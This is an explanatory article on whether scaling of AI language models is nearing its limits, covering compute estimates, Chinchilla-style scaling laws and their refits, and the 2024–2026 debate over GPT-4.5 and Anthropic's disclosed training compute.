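# Is the scaling of AI models close to its limits?

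## What is being scaled, and how far has each dimension been pushed?

Scaling an AI model means building a system of roughly the same kind with more adjustable numbers inside it, more training text and more computing power. This practice produced the best-known language models. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, could keep a paragraph more or less on topic. GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023) kept much of its basic design but were trained with far more text and computing power, and could translate, write working programs and pass professional exams.

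Since about 2024, a number of researchers and journalists have argued that the scaling of AI models is close to its limits. If scale produced the progress of the last few years and cannot grow much further, then machines that match people across the board are further away than that progress suggests. The argument is hard to test, partly because "scale" covers several quantities that have grown at very different speeds, including one that, on the best public evidence, has barely tripled since 2020.

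### Parameters, tokens and compute

A language model is a very large formula, and its parameters are the numbers in it that training adjusts. A dense model uses all its parameters to process every piece of text. A sparse model contains many sub-networks and sends each piece of text through only a few of them, so it has two sizes. Its total parameters determine how much memory it needs, and its active parameters, those used for a given piece of text, determine how much computation that piece requires. A sparse model with 800 billion total and 100 billion active parameters needs about as much computation per word as a dense model with 100 billion parameters, but eight times the memory.

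Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Engineers measure a training run's data by the number of tokens the model processes, so text processed twice counts twice.

Computing power, or compute, is measured in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication or addition. Developers use compute at different stages of a model's life. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the score from this stage, the pretraining loss, as a measure of how well the raw model compresses text. Jared Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In reinforcement learning (RL), which follows pretraining, the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts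 that score well. Kaplan says a model learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant at this stage, and that the pretraining loss does not measure any of this. Inference compute is what the finished model uses when people run it, including to generate the tokens it reasons with before it answers.

### Six times parameters times tokens

For pretraining, these quantities are tied together by a rule of thumb:

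training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per active parameter needed to train on one token. To process the token, the model multiplies by each active parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the same formula to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The rule leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text being processed, but it is good enough for comparing models.

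GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, all of them active, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens gives about 3e23 FLOP (3 followed by 23 zeros) of training compute. By the same rule, an illustrative sparse model with 100 billion active parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens, would need 6e25 FLOP. That is about 190 times GPT-3's total, even though the sparse model uses less compute per token. Using total parameters instead of active ones would overstate a sparse model's compute by the ratio of total to active, often eightfold or more.

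Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about two operations per active parameter per token. A model's total inference compute therefore matches its pretraining compute once it has processed three times as many tokens for users as it saw in pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, predicts that a given model's lifetime inference compute and training compute will be roughly comparable. RL involves both inference and training, because the model generates attempts and then learns from them. Each token it trains on takes at least eight operations per parameter, and more when the developer discards many attempts.

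### Five times a year, until about 2024

Developers now publish few of these figures, so the history rests on outside estimates, mostly from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps a public database of AI models. Epoch can apply the rule above when a company discloses parameters and tokens, or work from the chips and the length of the run when it knows those. For GPT-4, *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the online publication Transformer, cites leaked data that put the run at around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At their top speed of about 3.1e14 operations a second each, those chips would have done some 6.4e25 FLOP in 95 days. Epoch's estimate is 2.1e25, which implies that they ran at a third of top speed, an ordinary rate for a run of that size. When Epoch has neither kind of information, it infers compute from benchmark scores. In a test on models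 whose compute it already knew, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the 90% range for the error extended to a factor of 5. Several figures for closed models are that uncertain.

The long-term trend is clear despite errors of this size. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. *AI in 2030* reports that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At fivefold a year, compute grows a hundredfold in just under three years. OpenAI's releases roughly matched that pace, as GPT-4 came less than three years after GPT-3 and took about 70 times the compute.

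OpenAI's training compute then fell behind its earlier trend. GPT-4.5 appeared in February 2025, two years after GPT-4, and Epoch AI estimates that it used 6.4e25 FLOP, only three times as much as GPT-4. Epoch labels this estimate low-precision. GPT-5 followed that summer. Continuing the trend would have required about 1e27 FLOP of pretraining, according to Transformer, but GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5.

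One reason was the supply of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a 1e27 FLOP run would take at least 200,000, probably more. A single run would therefore have tied up around half the company's chips for three months, when they were also needed to serve customers and run experiments. Training a model a hundred times larger every two years requires ten times more capacity each year, which You considers unrealistic. He thinks doing so every three years might be feasible, since that requires a fivefold increase each year. The other reason was that RL had begun to deliver comparable gains at a small fraction of the cost.

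Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 1e26 FLOP, at an estimated 4.6e26. Grok 4 followed in July 2025 at about 5e26, and Epoch AI still lists it as the largest known training run. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year from there, it would be near 5e27 in December 2026. No run of that size is publicly known. A laboratory might well not disclose such a run, but Josh You predicted in 2025 that the next run at 1e27 would not come before 2027.

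### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, gave a rare first-hand figure for training compute on X on 4 December 2026. He wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP each to train, many of them far less, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He included among them "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes RL, so it covers both stages of training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the web forum LessWrong.

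Anthropic had made a similar statement in 2025, when it told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that its Sonnet 3.7 model was not a 1e26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note by Mollick that the programmer Simon Willison reposted. The company added that future models would be much bigger, and some probably are. The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of model sizes on LessWrong, argued in reply to backslashN that the exceptions are probably the largest models, namely Fable and Mythos (two versions of Anthropic's biggest released model) and perhaps Opus 5.5 from the tier below. Nesov guesses 3e26 FLOP for Fable 5.0.

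Nesov's revisions suggest how far off informed outsiders had been. He had guessed that the Opus 4 models of late 2025 and 2026 had 650 billion active parameters and were trained on 120 tokens for each of them, which comes to 3e26 FLOP by the rule above. After McCandlish's statement, he moved to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, which makes 27 trillion tokens and 7e25 FLOP, a quarter of the earlier figure. He also cut his expectation for Anthropic's next large pretraining run, which the company has postponed to January 2027, from 6e27 FLOP to 1.5e27. Part of that second cut comes from his switch from assuming 8-bit arithmetic to assuming 16-bit arithmetic, which takes more computing resources per operation. A FLOP count alone doesn't show this difference.

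Epoch AI had estimated that Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, took 1.5e26 FLOP to train. It labeled the estimate "speculative" and gave a likely range of 5e25 to 2e26. McCandlish spoke only of 2026 releases, so this doesn't directly contradict the estimate, but the lower half of the range now seems more likely. Epoch's projection of the number of very large models now looks less accurate. Based on the trend at the time, it expected around 30 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027, but Anthropic, one of the few companies that can afford to train them, seems to have contributed only a handful.

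According to 机器之心, Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms now account for most of the growth in capability, so the total FLOP of a run has become a poor guide to what the model can do. He even thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without any single run above 1e26 FLOP. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, but says much of it goes into experiments, synthetic data (training text that models write) and RL. This makes McCandlish's number somewhat ambiguous, because if a large model writes the training data for a smaller one, the smaller model's run can appear to need little compute even though it depends on a run that used a lot.

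Anthropic also has an interest in reporting a low compute figure for its own models. Laws in California and New York use 1e26 FLOP to define a frontier model, and the company has argued since June 2026 for lowering that threshold to 1e25, an argument that a low figure supports. Its figure is still better evidence than outsiders' guesses.

### Which dimension has grown most?

The table compares the dimensions, starting from GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-2's compute is derived from a comparison in Transformer, which equates 1e27 FLOP with about a million GPT-2 training runs. The 2024 entries use Llama 3.1, a dense model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, because Epoch AI has a high-precision estimate of its compute (3.8e25 FLOP). Dividing that estimate by six times the number of parameters gives 15.6 trillion tokens. For inference, the best recent series is in Epoch AI's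 *AI scaling*, which tracks the capacity to run models as agents, meaning on long tasks with many steps.

| Dimension | 2019–2020 | Latest usable figure | Growth | Source of the later figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 1.5 billion (GPT-2), 175 billion (GPT-3) | 405 billion (Llama 3.1, 2024); perhaps 450 billion (Opus 4 models) | over 100× from 2019 to 2020, then about 1.2× a year | Epoch AI; Nesov in backslashN |
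| Total parameters | the same as active | perhaps 3.6 trillion (Opus 4 models, if one parameter in eight is active) | about 1.7× a year since 2020 | Nesov in backslashN |
| Training tokens | 300 billion (GPT-3) | 15.6 trillion (Llama 3.1) | 2.7× a year | Epoch AI; growth rate from Epoch AI |
| Training compute, largest known run | 1e21 FLOP (GPT-2), 3e23 (GPT-3) | 5e26 FLOP (Grok 4, 2025) | about 5× a year since 2020; no known record since July 2025 | Epoch AI |
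| RL compute | none in GPT-2 or GPT-3 | cost approaching that of pretraining by late 2025 | very fast; no public series | Transformer |
| Inference compute | no comparable figure | capacity for agents | 4.6× in the year to late 2026 | Epoch AI |

Training compute has grown far more than any other dimension over the whole period, and the largest known run of 2025 used about half a million times as much as GPT-2. Compute is proportional to the product of active parameters and training tokens, and its growth came first mainly from parameters and then mainly from tokens. Between GPT-2 and GPT-3, parameters rose more than a hundredfold while tokens rose perhaps threefold. Between GPT-3 and Llama 3.1, compute rose 120-fold, with tokens up by a factor of 52 and parameters by 2.3. Active parameters, the ones used to process each token, have grown the least of the dimensions in the table, contrary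 to the common view that companies spent the last few years simply training larger and larger models. Total parameters have grown faster because sparse designs use only some of them on each token, so adding more takes little extra compute.

Ranking the dimensions by recent growth changes the order again. The size of the largest known training run has been flat since mid-2025. Over the latest year in Epoch AI's series, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times while the underlying raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times, and in May 2026 Epoch AI judged that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. RL grew even faster, from almost nothing, but may not keep up that pace. Transformer cites Epoch researchers who wrote in 2025 that growth in post-training (RL and the other stages after pretraining) could probably not last much more than another year.

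### The argument, and three meanings of "limit"

With the quantities separated, the sceptical argument can be set out as premises and a conclusion:

1. Progress in AI since about 2019 came mainly from one dimension, the scale of training.
2. That dimension is near its limit.
3. AI systems still fall short of people in other respects.
4. Therefore they will go on falling short for some time.

Each premise has serious defenders, though they don't always accept the others. *AI in 2030* holds a very strong version of the first. Its introduction begins, "Compute scaling is the key to AI progress," and it treats better algorithms and more data as important mainly because they let developers use more compute. It also grants much of the third premise, listing weaknesses in the models of its day: confident falsehoods, unreliable chains of reasoning, trouble using long documents to solve hard problems,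 and difficulty acting in the real world. But it rejects the second premise, and expects the largest models of 2030 to take 1,000 times the compute of the largest at the time of writing. By contrast, Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, cites growing evidence that the pretraining paradigm "may be hitting a wall". Caputo also writes in the same passage that the major companies are turning to reasoning at inference time to raise capabilities instead, which is a reason to doubt the conclusion even if the second premise is true.

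Kaplan's account casts doubt on the first premise. If better algorithms have produced most of the recent gains, a halt in the growth of training runs would remove only the smaller source of progress. McCandlish's figure also bears on the second premise, but it doesn't by itself show whether scaling is near its limit. Frontier models trained with under 1e26 FLOP may have a lot of room to grow, since xAI has already used 5e26 on one run. Or Anthropic may keep its runs small because larger ones return too little, which would be evidence of a limit.

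The argument also fails if "scale" changes meaning between its premises. The first premise is most plausible when "scale" means compute of every kind, including RL, inference and the experiments behind better methods, while the second is most plausible when it means something much narrower, such as pretraining on text written by people. Even with one meaning throughout, the argument must also assume that no other dimension or new method will close the remaining gaps in the meantime.

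"Limit" is also ambiguous. It may mean shrinking returns, where each further increase in an input brings a smaller improvement than the one before. Suppose every tenfold increase in training compute brings the same modest improvement. Then progress never stops, but its speed depends entirely on how fast compute grows. If compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes 17 months. At OpenAI's pace between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, a little under 1.8 times a year, it takes almost four years.

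A limit to scaling may mean running out of good training text, chips, electricity or money. Scaling can hit a resource limit while returns are still excellent, and the limit can also recede, as it does when a new data centre opens.

A limit may also mean an absolute floor under prediction error. Text is not fully predictable, and no model can reliably predict which way a reported coin toss came down, so some of the pretraining loss will remain at any scale. This is the only one of the three limits that no amount of money could move. A model close to it would be about as good at predicting the next word as anything can be, but how well it would reason, plan or do a job is a separate question.

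## How much does a model improve for each increase in scale?

Scaling laws are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. They predict a model's pretraining loss from its parameters, training tokens or compute, and they include both diminishing returns and a minimum prediction error. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. Lower is better. A loss of 1.94 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%, and a loss of 1.81 means about 16%.

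### The laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published the first influential scaling laws for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They found that the loss followed a power law, which means that multiplying an input, such as parameters or compute, by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. Doubling the parameters cut it by 5%, and a tenfold increase in compute, used as efficiently as possible, cut it by about 11%. They saw no flattening at the top of their range, though they noted that the trend had to flatten before the loss reached zero.

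The 2020 laws also implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. The industry's largest models soon seemed to follow this approach. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, yet both were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, like the smaller GPT-3.

Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) overturned this recipe. The researchers trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one experiment, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets and looked for the size with the lowest loss. A model that is too small can't absorb the data, and one that is too large uses up the budget before it has seen enough text, so the lowest loss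 is at a size in between. As the budget increased, the best results came from increasing parameters and tokens at about the same rate, with roughly 20 tokens for each parameter, whereas GPT-3 had fewer than two.

Chinchilla, a model trained to test the result, used the same compute budget as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and over four times the tokens (1.4 trillion). It clearly outperformed Gopher. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points higher.

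### Why the two disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run, which brings a last drop in the loss. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, so the losses they measured partway through came before that drop. This made training on less data look worse than it was.

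This explanation is still repeated, but it is probably not the main one. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result in 2024 and traced the gap to three other causes. Kaplan and colleagues had not counted the computation in the model's last layer, which calculates a probability for each of about 50,000 possible tokens and accounts for a large share of a small model's total. They had not tuned the training settings to each model's size. They had also started every run with a warm-up of 3,000 steps, during which the learning rate climbs to its full value. At about half a million tokens a step, the warm-up took 1.6 billion tokens, which by the 20-token rule is the entire training of a model with 80 million parameters. These faults distorted the small runs more than the large ones, which changed the slope of the line fitted to them. Once Porian and colleagues had corrected all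 three, their results agreed closely with Chinchilla's, and they found that carefully lowering the learning rate was not essential.

Developers use scaling laws to plan training runs they can afford only once, so a badly fitted law is expensive. Lilian Weng's June 2026 review, *Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Learning*, describes the laws as essentially about how to divide scarce compute between parameters and data. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) warn that the choice of equation, the training setup and the optimization method can each change the fitted law and the conclusion drawn from it. They also found that most of the roughly 50 papers they surveyed left out details needed to check the fit.

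Even if the fit is correct, 20 tokens per parameter is best only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. A company that expects heavy use will train a smaller model for longer, because a smaller model costs less per token to serve. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 39 tokens per parameter.

### A hundred times the compute halves what is left

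Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted one formula to all their runs, in which L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The N term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the D term is the loss added by its limited training text. The 1.69 is the irreducible loss, which remains however large N and D become.

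For Chinchilla, the size penalty is 0.083 and the data penalty is 0.163, so the predicted loss is 1.94. Multiplying both parameters and tokens by ten, which takes 100 times the compute, lowers the size penalty to 0.038, the data penalty to 0.086 and the predicted loss to 1.81. The reducible part of the loss, which is the sum of the two penalties, halves from 0.247 to 0.124. Another hundredfold increase in compute halves it again but lowers the loss by only 0.06.

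| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6e23 FLOP | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 6e25 FLOP | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 6e27 FLOP | 1.75 | 1.85 |

The last row would take more than ten times the compute of the largest known training run. The last column uses constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which refit the formula to 240 of the original data points, recovered from the colours in a published chart. The refit has a higher floor of 1.82 and slightly better returns, so a hundredfold increase in compute removes 56% of the reducible loss. In the original fit, a setup error made the fitting program stop too early, which the DeepMind team confirmed. The 2022 paper also rounded one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, enough to shift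 the data penalty by about 13%. The early stop explains why that paper's formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while its other two methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The refit also gives about 20.

With either set of constants, returns diminish from the first step. This follows from the shape of the formula, and it was already true in 2020, when GPT-3 was new and few people were talking about limits to scaling. If a developer finds that the latest tenfold increase in compute improved a model less than the one before, that is the result the scaling law predicts. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, similarly argues that the laws are useful because they make progress predictable despite diminishing returns. Lu adds that "compute" in these formulas is an abstraction, so the resources actually needed for the next step depend on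 efficiency as well as on the exponent.

Evidence of a new limit would be a large training run that ended with a higher loss than the curve from smaller runs predicted. The run would need to use fresh text, because repeated text follows different scaling laws. Only developers can make this comparison for frontier models, and they rarely publish the losses, though Anthropic released some in December 2026.

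### Is any model near the irreducible loss?

Hoffmann and colleagues identify the 1.69 with the "entropy of natural text", the unpredictability that would remain for an ideal predictor. Nobody has measured this floor directly. It comes from extending the fitted curve to infinite model size and data, so any error in the fit affects it. The 2022 and 2024 estimates of the floor differ by 0.12, about as much as the hundredfold increase in compute lowered the loss in the example above. The two estimates can't both be right, because the older formula predicts a loss of 1.81 for a 700-billion-parameter model, which is just under the newer floor.

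As a rough guide, the formula gives the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 a reducible loss of 0.13 with the 2022 constants and 0.08 with the 2024 ones. An ideal predictor would then typically give the right token a probability only 8% to 14% higher, in relative terms, than Llama does. The largest models are probably quite close to the lowest possible average loss on next-token prediction.

This is a long extrapolation from models of at most 16 billion parameters. The floor also varies with the text. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that some of their constants depend on how a model divides text into tokens and have no fundamental meaning. Chinchilla needed 0.34 bits per byte to encode code from GitHub and 0.68 to encode a collection of books. A developer who adds more code to the training mix will therefore lower the loss without making the model better.

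A model whose average loss is close to the floor also has more room to improve than it seems to. The loss is an average per token, and small differences add up over a passage. A model with a loss of 1.81 gives a typical 100-token passage about 200,000 times the probability that a model with a loss of 1.94 does. Many tokens are easy to predict, such as the second half of a famous name. The few that depend on having followed an argument or done a sum barely affect the average. A commenter on the forum post *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* cites a 2020 paper on other kinds of generative model, in which performance on tasks such as classification kept improving as the loss approached its floor.

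### The scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the scaling laws should have worried people more than they did. In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), he points out that OpenAI's straight-line graphs use logarithmic scales on both axes, which hides how steeply the required compute rises. In the 2020 law, the loss falls with compute raised to the power 0.05, so halving it, say from 6 to 3, takes 20 doublings of compute, or about a million times as much. If accuracy is the inverse of the loss, compute must grow as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists usually become pessimistic about a method at much lower powers, since those they meet in practice are rarely higher than three. Ord told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the field had increased compute a million-fold and halved the error, that another halving would take another million-fold increase, and that progress would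 "probably" end with the one after that.

Ord's arithmetic is right, but it applies to the total loss under a scaling law in which loss can fall toward zero. Under the 2022 formula, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, because 1.69 of it is irreducible. The reducible part halves with every hundredfold increase in compute. Neither the total loss nor the reducible part measures what people want from a model.

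Ord accepts much of this. Ord calls progress impressive per year but poor per dollar, and thinks the scaling laws drew enthusiasm because there was so much room to spend more. A big company could afford a training run thousands of times larger than any before it, and the run could pay for itself if the resulting model replaced a lot of human labour. The financial returns might then grow much faster than the technical scores. Ord also sees hope in the poor returns, arguing that people learn without reading the whole internet, so methods that scale much better must exist, and whoever finds one will have enormous data centres ready to run it.

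### What does a small fall in loss buy?

Comparing Chinchilla with Gopher gives a first idea of how much ability improves as loss falls. The 2022 formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, a difference of less than 3%, and Chinchilla scored seven points higher on MMLU. However, the same drop in loss doesn't always come with the same gain in ability, and models with equal loss can differ in ability.

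In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks to find where predictability disappears. The probability that a model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it might write, rises quite regularly with compute. On a set of science questions called ARC-Challenge, the correlation between this probability and compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. But a multiple-choice score depends on whether the correct answer has a higher probability than a few particular wrong ones. If training raises the probability of the right answer from 4% to 8% and that of a wrong answer from 3% to 9%, the model now gets the question wrong even though it has become better at predicting the right answer. When Schaeffer and colleagues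 compared the correct answer only with the other options, the share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 fell to 40%. Scoring each answer as simply right or wrong lowered the correlations further.

In December 2025 a team at Apple challenged the view that benchmark scores are unpredictable. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ignored the loss and fitted accuracy directly to training compute, using 130 experiments. Their formula is a power law in the negative logarithm of accuracy:

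−log(accuracy) = A / compute^α

where A and α differ from one benchmark to the next. After fitting it to smaller runs, they predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute and missed by 1.5 percentage points on average. Methods that first predict the loss and then convert it into a score missed by more than 4, because the errors of the two stages compound.

The formula helps explain why progress on a benchmark can look sudden and then appear to stall. If multiplying compute by some fixed factor halves −log(accuracy), a model that starts at 1% accuracy goes to 10%, 32%, 56%, 75% and 87% with successive multiplications. The gains are 9, 22, 25, 19 and 12 points, although each step has the same effect on −log(accuracy).

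The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Schaeffer and colleagues tracked single questions, while Krajewski and colleagues predicted averages over whole benchmarks, where much of the noise cancels out. Krajewski and colleagues' result covers only dense models that had not been through RL, and their largest runs used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of the largest known run. Their fits left out runs that scored less than five points above chance, so the formula can't predict when an ability will first appear. The results also depended on the training data, since scores on mathematics and code stayed near chance when the team trained on ordinary web text alone.

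Extrapolation can also fail because people find better ways to use a model. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, extrapolated the pass rate of AI-written computer programs. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million had lifted the pass rate from about 65% to about 75%. On that trend, a billion-dollar model would reach only about 80%, and a trillion-dollar model 90%. By the time CSET published these figures, the record pass rates were already higher because users had become more inventive with existing models. The trend may have been sound for one way of using a model, but it was a poor forecast of what AI could do. One simple way to get better results is to let a model try several times. Krajewski and colleagues found that the chance of at least one correct program rises predictably with the number of attempts,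 and that models trained with more compute gain more from each extra attempt.

### From 99% to 99.9%

A small gain in accuracy is worth most when a model must be right many times in a row. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a simple case in which a task is a chain of steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins everything. The chance of completing t steps is then p^t, and the length of task that the model completes half the time is

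H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, H is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. A gain of 0.9 percentage points, which would hardly show on an ordinary benchmark, therefore makes the achievable task ten times longer. At high accuracy, halving the error rate doubles the length. A series of models with accuracies of 98%, 99%, 99.5% and 99.75% would seem to be levelling off on a test of single steps, while the length of the tasks they could finish doubled each time. Sinha and colleagues note that this fits the finding by METR, a research organisation, that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete has been doubling every seven months.

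The formula shows how much higher accuracy helps, but not that scaling a model raises its accuracy. To test that, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. At every turn it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The researchers tested two families of open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the larger models kept the total correct for many more turns. There was no sign of diminishing returns, though the range of sizes was narrow.

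Even so, the best of them fell below 50% within 15 turns. Under the formula, that corresponds to an accuracy of about 95% per turn, well below the near-perfect start, so the models must have become worse over the turns. This was partly because the text grew longer and partly because of the models' own mistakes. Inserting wrong answers into the record of earlier turns made later errors more likely. Larger models coped better with length but were just as vulnerable to past errors. Models trained with RL to reason before answering did not have this weakness. They could also do far more in a single turn. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 additions with at least 80% reliability, while large models that answered directly failed at more than about six.

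Adding up numbers is very different from real work, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, and an agent on a real task can sometimes undo a mistake. But a constant failure rate may still be a reasonable assumption for real tasks. Ord has argued that the way AI agents' success declines on longer tasks can be explained by a fixed risk of failing in each minute that a person would need for the work. In his model too, halving the risk doubles the length of task that an agent can complete. But that length grows only as long as the risk keeps falling. If 0.5% of steps go wrong for a reason that scale can't remove, such as an ambiguous instruction, the length stops growing at about 140 steps, however large the model, unless the model can notice and repair its errors.

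## Did making models larger stop paying off in 2024 and 2025?

In November 2024, news organisations reported that new models at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had improved less than the companies had hoped. For two years, outsiders could judge those reports only by the models the companies released. OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining losses of their models in November and December 2026, so anyone can now check part of the 2024 reports.

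### From Marcus's essay to the reports of 2024

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long criticised deep learning, the family of methods behind language models. In March 2022 he published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus. Marcus pointed out that the scaling laws are regularities observed over a certain range and may stop holding, like Moore's law for computer chips. He also argued that they measure the wrong thing, because a model can get better at predicting words without getting better at understanding or at telling the truth. He thought deep learning might already be approaching diminishing returns, and wanted researchers to combine it with older methods that use explicit rules to manipulate symbols.

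GPT-4 came out a year later and did far better than its predecessor on professional exams, which made claims that progress had hit a wall look premature. The complaint that scaling laws predict the wrong quantity held up better, since GPT-4 still produced false statements in a confident tone. Data on loss can't settle that complaint, but they can show whether the scaling laws stopped holding.

In 2024 the claim that scaling had hit a wall returned, this time from inside the AI companies. The Information, a technology news site, reported on 9 November that OpenAI employees who had tried the company's next large model, code-named Orion, found it a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Some of them thought it was no more reliable than GPT-4 at writing code. Four days later, Bloomberg reported that Orion had missed OpenAI's internal targets, that a new version of Google's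 Gemini had fallen short of expectations, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus had improved on its predecessor by less than its size and cost seemed to justify. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered on X that there was no wall.

These reports described disappointment, which depends on what people expected, and included no losses to compare with a prediction. It was also hard to draw conclusions from models that were never released, such as Claude 3.5 Opus. In December 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic had finished training it, that it had improved about as much as the scaling laws implied, and that the company preferred to use it privately to improve a smaller and cheaper model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief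 executive, later denied that a larger model had played any part in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without access to the larger model, outsiders could not check either account.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5 and called it the company's largest model. Developers paid $75 per million tokens they sent it, thirty times the price of GPT-4o, the company's standard model. Altman warned that it would not top the benchmarks.

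GPT-4.5 clearly beat GPT-4o. In OpenAI's own tests, it scored 37% on the AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, and 71% on a set of graduate-level science questions, while GPT-4o scored 9% and 54%. But o3-mini, a small and far cheaper model that OpenAI had trained with RL to reason before answering, scored 87% and 80%. Many users praised GPT-4.5's writing, but few could say what justified its price, and Marcus took the release as confirmation of what he had been saying. In April OpenAI announced that in July it would withdraw the model from its service for developers.

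Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used three times the training compute of GPT-4, while GPT-4 used about 70 times that of GPT-3. Under the 2022 scaling law, a hundredfold increase in compute halves the reducible loss, so a 70-fold increase cuts it by 47% and a threefold increase by 15%. Better training methods presumably helped GPT-4.5 too, but even if they made the run equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, the expected cut would be only 29%. Employees who expected another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 were therefore bound to be disappointed, and their disappointment by itself is weak evidence that the scaling law had failed.

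The price was a better reason to stop making models larger, since in early 2025 RL was bringing comparable gains for far less money. This would have been true even if pretraining had been improving exactly as expected.

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5, used less training compute than GPT-4.5. In November 2025 SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run for a widely deployed new frontier model since GPT-4o, released in May 2024. OpenAI had pretrained GPT-4.5 at full scale but never deployed it widely. The Information reported around the same time that OpenAI was developing a new base model, code-named Shallotpeat, partly to fix faults in its pretraining process.

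Google, however, released Gemini 3 in the same month, and Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, wrote that the improvement over the previous version was as large as any the team had seen. He credited better pretraining as well as better post-training. If pretraining itself had reached a limit, Google should have run into it too.

### OpenAI publishes its losses

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released measurements that the company had kept private. He admitted that they would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but he wanted laboratories to agree on limits based partly on this measure. He thinks most techniques in modern AI merely harness an intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a huge body of data.

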